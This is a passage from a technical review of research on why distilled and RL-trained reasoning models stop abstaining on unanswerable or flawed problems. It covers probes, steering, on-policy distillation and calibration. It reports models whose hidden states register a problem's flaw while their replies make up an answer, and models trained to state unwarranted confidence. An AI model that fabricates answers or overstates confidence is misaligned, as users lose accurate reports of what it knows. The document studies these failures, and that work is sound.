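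The best evidence that the models can still abstain comes from an intervention that leaves their weights unchanged. Liu and colleagues ran the probe while the model was reasoning. When the estimated probability that a problem was unanswerable passed a threshold, they inserted an instruction not to guess and encouraged the model to stop early. On SUM, abstention rose from 17% to 61% for the distilled Llama and from 21% to 74% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student. All five models ended up abstaining at rates between 61% and 78%, much closer together than before. Accuracy on answerable problems changed by at most 2.5 percentage points, so the probe was reasonably selective.

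Much of the increase in abstention comes from the inserted instruction, which mentions signs of missing information and tells the model to reply "I don't know". Without it, the early stop raised abstention only to 26% for the distilled Llama and 44% for the Qwen student. But the timing of the intervention comes from a probe of the model's own activations. For the Qwen student, intervening when the probe signaled produced an abstention rate of 74%, compared with 42% when intervening whenever the model's interim answer was "I don't know". The hidden states therefore contained information that the model did not express even when asked.

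### Instruct and reasoning versions

All five of those models are distilled, so their probe scores can't show whether reasoning training strengthened or weakened the signal. Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, compared reasoning models with instruct models. They used problems from ReliableMath, which has 313 solvable mathematics problems and 1,102 unsolvable variants made by removing or contradicting information.

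They trained two probes for each model. The knowledge probe predicts whether the problem is solvable. The verbalisation probe predicts whether the response treats it as solvable, according to a Llama judge that agreed closely with human annotators. The two probes gave opposite results on one contradictory problem, which was to count the licence plates whose two letters must be both different and the same. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 1,170. The knowledge probe's score of +0.72 classified the problem as unsolvable, while the verbalisation probe's score of −2.59 correctly predicted that the model would treat it as solvable.

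The table shows each probe's AUROC, then the correlation between the two probes' scores on unsolvable problems, first where the model abstained and then where it made up an answer.

| Model | Knowledge | Verbalisation | Correlation, abstained | Correlation, made up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.655 | 0.844 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.728 | 0.902 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
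| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 0.790 | 0.831 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 0.872 | 0.937 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 0.824 | 0.850 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 0.851 | 0.929 | 0.68 | 0.46 |

In every pair, the reasoning version has the higher knowledge score. If reasoning training had destroyed the ability to detect flaws, the score should have fallen. The correlations suggest that the problem is in reporting the flaws. They drop whenever a model makes up an answer, and they drop more in each reasoning version than in its instruct counterpart. For the two Llama models, the drop is 0.22 in the reasoning version and 0.14 in the instruct version.

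Changing the prompt had a similar effect. Xiros and colleagues told the models that a problem might be unsolvable and counted how often each probe's prediction changed. In the instruct Llama, this hint changed only the verbalisation prediction on 19% of the unsolvable problems and only the knowledge prediction on 18%. In the distilled Llama, the figures were 27% and 9%, which suggests that the hint mostly changed whether the distilled model reported the flaw rather than whether it registered it.

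This comparison favours the reasoning models in one respect, because their scores in the table come from tokens in the final response, after a long trace in which they may already have discussed the flaw. The instruct models had no separate trace. But Xiros and colleagues also tested the probes throughout the distilled Llama's trace. The knowledge probe did better than chance from the earliest part, and its performance stayed roughly level. The verbalisation probe started lower but later overtook it. The model thus seems to encode something about solvability early and reach a verdict gradually.

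The starting points also differ. The distilled Llama did not start from the instruct version. The thinking versions of Qwen3 were likewise released in parallel with the instruct versions, and their scores don't isolate the effect of either training route.

With a knowledge score of 0.73, the probe still ranks a solvable example above an unsolvable one about a quarter of the time, so some made-up answers may come from flaws the model did not detect. Liu and colleagues obtained 0.88 for the same distilled Llama, but they used different problems and reduced noise by averaging many readings from each trace, while Xiros and colleagues scored each token separately.

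#### The gap in ordinary instruct models

In a second study of the same benchmark, *More Capable, Less Faithful*, Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos (2026) tested only instruct models, in English, French and Greek. They measured how often the knowledge probe's prediction agreed with the verdict in the response. The table gives the agreement on unsolvable problems in English, first with a standard prompt and then with one that allowed "unsolvable" as an answer.

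| Model | Standard prompt | Prompt allowing "unsolvable" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 40% | 51% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 48% | 77% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 51% | 80% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 27% | 76% |

Under the standard prompt, the two Qwen models declared about a quarter of the unsolvable problems unsolvable, and most of the others did so less often. Instruct models therefore also leave many flaws unreported, so reasoning training can at most have widened an existing gap. For nearly every model, a single probe trained on all three languages did at least as well as a separate probe for each language, which makes it less likely that the signal is an artifact of English wording.

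#### Whether the signal affects the reply

Xiros and colleagues tested whether models use the information that a probe detects by adding a multiple of the probe's direction w to the hidden state as the model wrote. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct, pushing along the verbalisation direction, alone or together with the knowledge direction, increased abstention on unsolvable problems. At high strength, it also increased abstention on solvable problems from about 1% to between 60 and 80%. Most of these false abstentions disappeared when the researchers pushed only at tokens where the knowledge probe already indicated a flaw.

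The same method had no effect on abstention in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or Gemma, although it moved the hidden states as intended. In these two models, the probe may detect information that plays no part in the decision to answer. Xiros and colleagues did not report steering for the reasoning versions, so it is unknown whether the stronger signal in the distilled Llama influences its replies. Reasoning training might have improved the model's general representation of problems, including whether they are solvable, without making its answers depend on that information.

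### Uncertainty about facts

Yao and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about factual questions, that distilled and RL-only models lose some of the uncertainty information in their hidden states. They trained a probe on TriviaQA to predict, from the hidden state at the last token of the question, whether a model would answer correctly. The paper gives these probe accuracies.

| Reasoning model | Route | Non-reasoning counterpart | Reasoning model |
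|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | Cold start, then RL | 68.1% | 70.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | Cold start, then RL | 61.1% | 65.1% |
| DeepMath-Zero | RL only | 54.5% | 34.4% |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | RL only | 53.9% | 15.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Trace distillation | 63.2% | 47.2% |

The table most likely repeats the models' answer accuracies by mistake. Nine of its ten figures, all except the one for MiMo's base model, are identical to the share of TriviaQA questions that each model answered correctly, which the paper reports elsewhere. If the table were correct, it would show severe damage from RL alone, somewhat less from distillation and none from a cold start followed by RL.

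The 15.5% figure can't be a sensible probe result. A two-way classifier with that accuracy would be right 84.5% of the time if its predictions were reversed. MiMo-7B-RL-Zero also answers only 15.5% of the questions correctly, so always predicting that its answer is wrong would be 84.5% accurate without using the hidden states. The table therefore provides no usable evidence that either route removed uncertainty information.

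Yao and colleagues' calibration results do not depend on this table. The largest increase in error, 0.073, was in the distilled model Qwen3-14B. But these results measure the models' outputs, and a model can give consistent wrong answers while its hidden states still carry a sign of doubt. Xi and colleagues found such a sign in Qwen3-14B with the probe they used to correct stated confidence.

Even a sound version of Yao and colleagues' experiment would not necessarily contradict the results on mathematics, because detecting a missing premise and detecting a gap in knowledge are separate abilities, and training could damage only the second. The probe on factual questions also reads a single hidden state before any reasoning, while the other probes read states throughout a trace or response. No valid comparison of hidden states has yet shown that distillation or reinforcement learning damages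 a model's ability to detect gaps in its knowledge.

### Whether the routes differ in what they damage

None of this evidence shows that distillation and RL cause different failures. In Fan and colleagues' comparison, doubt appeared most often in the traces of s1.1 and least often in those of DeepSeek's student model, and both models are distilled. QwQ's traces expressed doubt almost as often as s1.1's, but QwQ abstained less. This suggests that RL mainly affects reporting, but QwQ may have been fine-tuned on reasoning traces before RL (a cold start), so the effect may not be due to RL alone. The solvability probes covered distilled models and Qwen3's thinking versions, but no model known to be trained with RL alone.

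Two studies follow hidden states through RL, although neither tests unsolvable problems. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) examined 13 checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B during RL with verifiable rewards. They planted mistakes in reasoning and trained probes to detect them. Their AUROC stayed between 0.80 and 0.84 across the checkpoints, a spread smaller than the confidence interval. A different probe told early checkpoints from late ones with an AUROC of 0.93 at the final answer token, but did little better than chance on the reasoning steps.

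We would expect that pattern if RL changes what a model reports more than what it detects. But accuracy on GSM8K rose only from 58.0% to 61.3%, so the training was mild. Detecting a planted mistake is also a different skill from noticing a missing premise.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) compared successive checkpoints of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on long addition. Probes recovered the carried digits about equally well after supervised fine-tuning and after RL. But the written reasoning changed: other checkpoints gave more correct answers when they used traces from the RL checkpoint. Changing the carry information inside the model did not reliably change its output, much as steering failed in Llama and Gemma.

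Hidden-state measurements could also change how researchers interpret the largest losses of detection. For example, after Peng and colleagues trained the distilled Llama with RL on solvable problems alone, it rarely labelled unsolvable problems as unsolvable. It may have lost the ability to recognise them, or it may only have stopped using the word "unsolvable".

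## What on-policy distillation shows about sampling and teacher signal

In on-policy distillation, the student generates the text and the teacher scores it. This helps separate the effect of which model generates the text from the effect of the training signal. If imitating another model's text causes the loss of abstention, a student trained this way should keep more of its abstentions than one trained on traces. If the training signal is the cause, the student's abstention rate should move towards its teacher's regardless of which model generates the text.

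### How the teacher's preference reaches the student

The student π writes a response y to a question x, and the teacher T gives its own probabilities for the token at each position t. Training minimises

L = average over student-written y of Σₜ KL(π(· | x, y₍before t₎) ‖ T(· | x, y₍before t₎))

where the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, is

KL(π ‖ T) = Σ over tokens v of π(v) log(π(v)/T(v)).

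This is the reverse KL, which weights each disagreement by the student's probability. The forward KL swaps π and T, so it weights by the teacher's probability. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) is the usual reference for the method. *Learning What to Imitate* (2026) points out that minimising the reverse KL amounts to maximising the teacher's expected preference along the student's text, so the method resembles RL with a reward for every token.

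Suppose the student has just written that James's sprint length is missing. Simplify what comes next to a choice between abstaining and assuming a length. The student abstains with probability q = 0.4 and the teacher with probability t = 0.1. The divergence is

0.4 log(0.4/0.1) + 0.6 log(0.6/0.9) ≈ 0.31

and its derivative with respect to the student's raw score for abstaining is

q(1 − q) × [log(q/t) − log((1 − q)/(1 − t))] = 0.24 × 1.79 ≈ 0.43.

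The derivative is positive, so updates make abstaining less likely until q reaches the teacher's 10%. With a teacher that abstains 90% of the time, the derivative is about −0.62 and the student learns to abstain more. The student wrote the text in both cases, and the teacher determined whether it learned to abstain more or less.

The factor q(1 − q) makes lost abstention hard to restore. If the student abstains 0.1% of the time and the teacher 90%, the reverse KL gradient towards abstaining is only 0.009, compared with 0.90 for the forward KL. Gao and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they tried to restore abstention with RL.

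The direction of the KL is a third factor. It often changes along with who writes the training text, because trace distillation uses the forward KL. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* varied the two separately. When the student, Qwen3-4B, wrote the text, it answered 11% of questions about new facts correctly after training with the reverse KL and 54% with the forward KL. The forward KL also gave 54% when the teacher wrote the text, so who wrote it made almost no difference to learning facts.

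### A teacher with the solution in front of it

In self-distillation, the same model serves as student and teacher. The student copy gets only the question, while the teacher copy also gets help such as a worked solution. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, argue that this teaches overconfidence. They had models state their confidence after each answer. A model that solves 40% of some type of problem might solve 95% when shown the solutions, so the teacher copy favours a stated confidence near 95%. The student learns to state that confidence too, although it won't have the solutions in actual use.

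Their formal argument has three parts:

- If the help carries information about whether the answer will be right, no rule based on the question alone can reproduce the teacher's chance of success. The best estimate from the question alone is the student's own success rate.
- If the help also narrows down the reasoning, the teacher's choices are less varied on average than those of a model without it. Matching them pushes the student towards more certainty than it has grounds for.
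- If developers pick help that raises the chance of success, the teacher's success rate is on average higher than the student's, so it is a biased target for the student's confidence.

The third part depends on how the help is selected. If the help were an unbiased sample of evidence, sometimes encouraging and sometimes not, the teacher's chances would average out to the student's. But developers deliberately choose correct solutions, so a biased selection is realistic.

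Zhang and colleagues tested two forms of self-distillation. SDFT gives the teacher a demonstration, and SDPO gives it feedback or a successful earlier attempt. In their fix, the student attempts each question several times, and the share of correct attempts becomes the confidence figure in both the student's text and the teacher's help. The rest of the training stays the same. The table shows average stated confidence, then the gap between confidence and accuracy in percentage points.

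| Model and task | Before | SDFT | SDFT with fix | SDPO | SDPO with fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science | 89.7%, +58.7 | 97.2%, +48.1 | 38.2%, −11.8 | 93.5%, +12.9 | 77.0%, −3.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use | 97.1%, +32.4 | 99.6%, +32.0 | 69.9%, −0.7 | 97.3%, +31.1 | 65.2%, −5.7 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, science | 83.1%, +49.3 | 88.2%, +43.0 | 52.9%, +8.1 | 94.9%, +31.9 | 86.7%, +22.7 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, tool use | 91.1%, +36.7 | 98.1%, +30.5 | 89.1%, +17.0 | 98.5%, +30.5 | 78.6%, +11.0 |

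Without the fix, self-distillation raised the models' confidence in all eight comparisons. The paper describes overconfidence, the gap between confidence and accuracy, as growing too, but in its table the gap narrowed every time because accuracy rose more than confidence.

The fix reduced the gap in every case, and accuracy changed by −0.4 to +4.7 points. Individual confidence figures, however, remained unreliable. For Qwen3-8B with SDFT on tool use, average confidence almost equalled accuracy, but the expected calibration error fell only from 0.321 to 0.228.

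The student wrote the reasoning both with and without the fix, so the difference comes from the confidence figures it learned from. Xi and colleagues found that a student's confidence also followed the figures in its training text when another model had written that text. Stated confidence therefore seems to follow its training target whether the student or another model writes the text.

Zhang and colleagues also trained models using RL with a correctness reward. The resulting models had higher calibration error than those trained with SDPO in three of the four model-task combinations, and lower error in the fourth. Training with an answer key and training with a teacher that had privileged information therefore led to broadly similar calibration problems.

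### Fewer words of doubt

A teacher given a worked solution also expresses less doubt in its reasoning. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) counted ten words that often signal doubt, including "wait", "perhaps" and "maybe", in traces by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. On 100 fairly hard problems, the model used 182.5 of these words per response on its own and 8.8 when the prompt contained a full solution with its reasoning. The responses were also much shorter, but the rate still fell from about 14 to 5 per 1,000 tokens. A solution without its reasoning had little effect, with 159.8 of these words per response.

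They then trained the model on 800 correct responses of each kind. Accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 54.8% to 51.0% after training on the unaided responses and to 20.2% after training on the solution-guided ones. The same model had written both sets and every answer was right, so neither a stronger writer nor wrong answers can explain the difference.

In a second experiment, the student wrote its own responses during training, and a copy of it that had the solution acted as the teacher and scored them. GPT-5.4 counted 21.4 expressions of uncertainty per response before training, 9.2 after self-distillation and 24.4 after RL on correctness. The student wrote its own responses in both training runs, so sampling alone can't explain why self-distillation removed so many of these expressions. Kim and colleagues report that self-distillation suppressed them whether the model trained on a fixed set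 of responses or on its own fresh ones, which suggests that the teacher's access to the solution was the cause.

RL did not always increase doubt. In Qwen3-8B with thinking mode on, both RL and self-distillation reduced it, though self-distillation reduced it more. Asking the solution-guided model to include as much uncertainty as possible raised its uncertainty count only from 8.8 to 31.4.

These counts of expressed doubt don't measure abstention, and the two can move in opposite directions. RL slightly increased doubt in the distilled Qwen model, yet Shi and colleagues found that RL on answerable problems lowered abstention. QwQ and s1.1 expressed doubt in nearly every trace on problems with a missing premise, but still usually answered.

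Self-distillation could still suppress the remarks that lead to an abstention. If the James problem were in the training set without its sprint length but with its original solution, the teacher could read "60 metres" in that solution and would then probably assign a low probability to the student's remark that the length is missing.

### Abstention on a reading test

Hou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive On-Policy Distillation via Dual-Branch Supervision*, did measure abstention, using SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which the passage doesn't answer some of the questions. They instructed the models to abstain on those questions. An answer missing from the passage is similar to a missing premise, because the model can detect both from the prompt.

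Their method adds a second teacher that is weaker than the student. It selects tokens for which the student's probability lies between those of the two teachers, with a margin of at least 0.05 on each side. For each selected token, it computes

Δ = log(strong teacher's probability / weak teacher's probability)

and the loss is

−Σ over selected tokens v of π(v) × tanh(Δᵥ).

The function tanh keeps each weight between −1 and 1. Suppose again that the decision is a single token, and that the strong teacher abstains with probability 0.7, the student with 0.4 and the weak teacher with 0.1. Abstaining then gets a weight of 0.96. The corresponding probabilities of answering are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, so answering gets a weight of −0.8. Both weights push the student towards abstaining.

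One set of runs used Qwen3 models, with 4 billion parameters for the strong teacher, 0.6 billion for the weak teacher and 1.7 billion for the student. The other used Llama models with 8, 1 and 3 billion parameters, respectively. The table gives the rate of correct abstention.

| Model | Qwen3 | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 55.68% | 46.24% |
| Strong teacher | 62.32% | 69.50% |
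| Weak teacher | 30.63% | 8.53% |
| Student, ordinary on-policy distillation (reverse KL) | 63.13% | 68.73% |
| Student, on-policy distillation with forward KL | 69.86% | 68.23% |
| Student, contrastive method | 71.59% | 73.04% |

With the ordinary reverse KL, both students ended within one point of their strong teacher, as expected from the objective. For Llama, this was a rise of 22 points. The contrastive students exceeded their teachers. The weaker model's guesses may have helped, but the contrast isn't necessary to exceed the teacher, because the Qwen3 student also did so with the forward KL and no weak teacher.

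The training questions favoured abstention. About 27% of the 8,080 questions for Qwen3 and 50% of the 16,359 for Llama were unanswerable. Hou and colleagues kept only questions that the strong teacher handled correctly at least once in eight attempts and the weak teacher never did, so the strong teacher had abstained at least once on every unanswerable question in the set. The usual correctness filter on answerable problems instead discards abstentions.

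*What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026) illustrates what can happen when the training text contains almost no refusals. Small student models trained on a teacher's responses gave new stereotyped answers, mostly to questions the teacher had refused to answer.

The SQuAD runs also tested only one direction of change, because both strong teachers abstained more often than their students did before training. The results show that a more cautious teacher can teach a student to abstain. They don't show whether a student that abstains often would lose the habit under a teacher that usually guesses, as R1 does. All the models ran with thinking mode off, so the experiment did not involve long reasoning traces.

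### Does on-policy training forget less?

The best argument that sampling matters comes from research on forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used either supervised fine-tuning or RL with a correctness reward to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use. At similar accuracy on the new task, the RL models kept more of their performance on six unrelated benchmarks. The difference was largest in mathematics, where the fine-tuning data were DeepSeek-R1 traces filtered for correct answers. This is close to the missing comparison between distillation and RL, because both methods started from the same model and used the same questions, but none of the six benchmarks tests abstention.

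Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the result to how far training moves a model from its starting point. The KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, predicted forgetting well in a small image-classification experiment (R² = 0.96) and less well in language models (R² = 0.71). They also prove that, under assumptions neural networks don't strictly meet, RL with a binary reward converges to the policy closest to the starting model among those that always earn the reward.

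Suppose a model solves a problem by its usual method in 29% of attempts and by the teacher's method in 1%, gets it wrong in 60% and abstains in 10%. The closest policy that is always correct keeps the two successful methods in their original proportions, at about 97% and 3%. Its divergence from the starting model is −log 0.30, or 1.2. A student that always copies the teacher's method has a divergence of −log 0.01, or 4.6. RL moves the model much less than copying the teacher does, but both reduce abstention from 10% to 0%.

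The proof does not show that abstention is preserved on the training questions, because a policy that always earns the reward never abstains. A model can also lose all its abstentions while its overall divergence from the starting model stays small. Going from 30% abstention to none, while keeping its other responses in the same proportions, gives a divergence of only −log 0.7, or 0.36.

The argument is stronger for ill-posed questions, which developers normally leave out of training. If training changes a model less, its new tendency to answer might carry over less to these questions. RL may therefore harm abstention on them less than distillation would, but the losses that Shi and colleagues measured show that RL still weakens it.

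#### Changing only the writer

It is also uncertain whether sampling explains the difference in forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues found that models trained by RL only on their correct attempts forgot about as little as those trained by ordinary RL, which suggests that penalties for wrong attempts do not explain why RL causes less forgetting. But a model fine-tuned on text from an RL-trained model also matched RL's results. A student can therefore forget little without writing its own training text, if training on that text makes it similar to the RL-trained model.

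Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, varied whether the student generated the training text while keeping the teacher's signal, the KL direction and the learning rate the same. In their main runs, 8-billion-parameter Llama teachers trained 1-billion-parameter students on medical, scientific and arithmetic problems. Training on student-generated text gave no consistent protection against forgetting. Whether or not the student generated the text, scores on seven other benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower learning rate and fell by 11 to 14 points at the higher one.

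These teachers' responses averaged 94 to 135 tokens, far shorter than R1's traces. Longer traces could move a student further from its normal way of writing. In a follow-up on mathematics with responses of about 620 tokens, the learning rate still affected forgetting the most, but there was only one run per condition.

One result from Piskorz and colleagues suggests how sampling could still protect abstention. They told the teacher to reason in Spanish. Students that wrote their own text and trained with the reverse KL mostly kept writing in English, while students trained with the other three combinations of writer and KL direction switched almost completely to Spanish. The researchers hypothesize that the teacher, given a response already in English, still assigns high probability to an English continuation.

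Abstention could survive in the same way. After a student writes "the sprint length is missing, so", even a teacher that seldom abstains might assign high probability to "the distance can't be determined". The student would then keep abstaining, even though its teacher rarely does so when writing the whole response itself. On SQuAD, the reverse-KL students matched their teachers' abstention rates, but those teachers were more cautious than the students had been before distillation, so the results don't rule this out.

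### Signal or sampling

The training signal seems to matter more than which model writes the training text, though the evidence is fairly firm for stated confidence and only tentative for abstention. Stated confidence followed its target whether the student or another model wrote the reasoning. For abstention, the best evidence that the signal matters is the reward experiment by Wei and colleagues, in which the model always wrote its own answers and only the reward changed. The SQuAD results show that a teacher's preferences can also affect abstention, but only demonstrate an increase, with unanswerable questions in the training set.

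No study has changed only whether the student or the teacher writes the training text and then measured abstention, so sampling may still have its own effect. A student that trains on its own text can still lose abstention, because a correctness reward can remove it and the reverse KL would push the student towards guessing if its teacher guesses.
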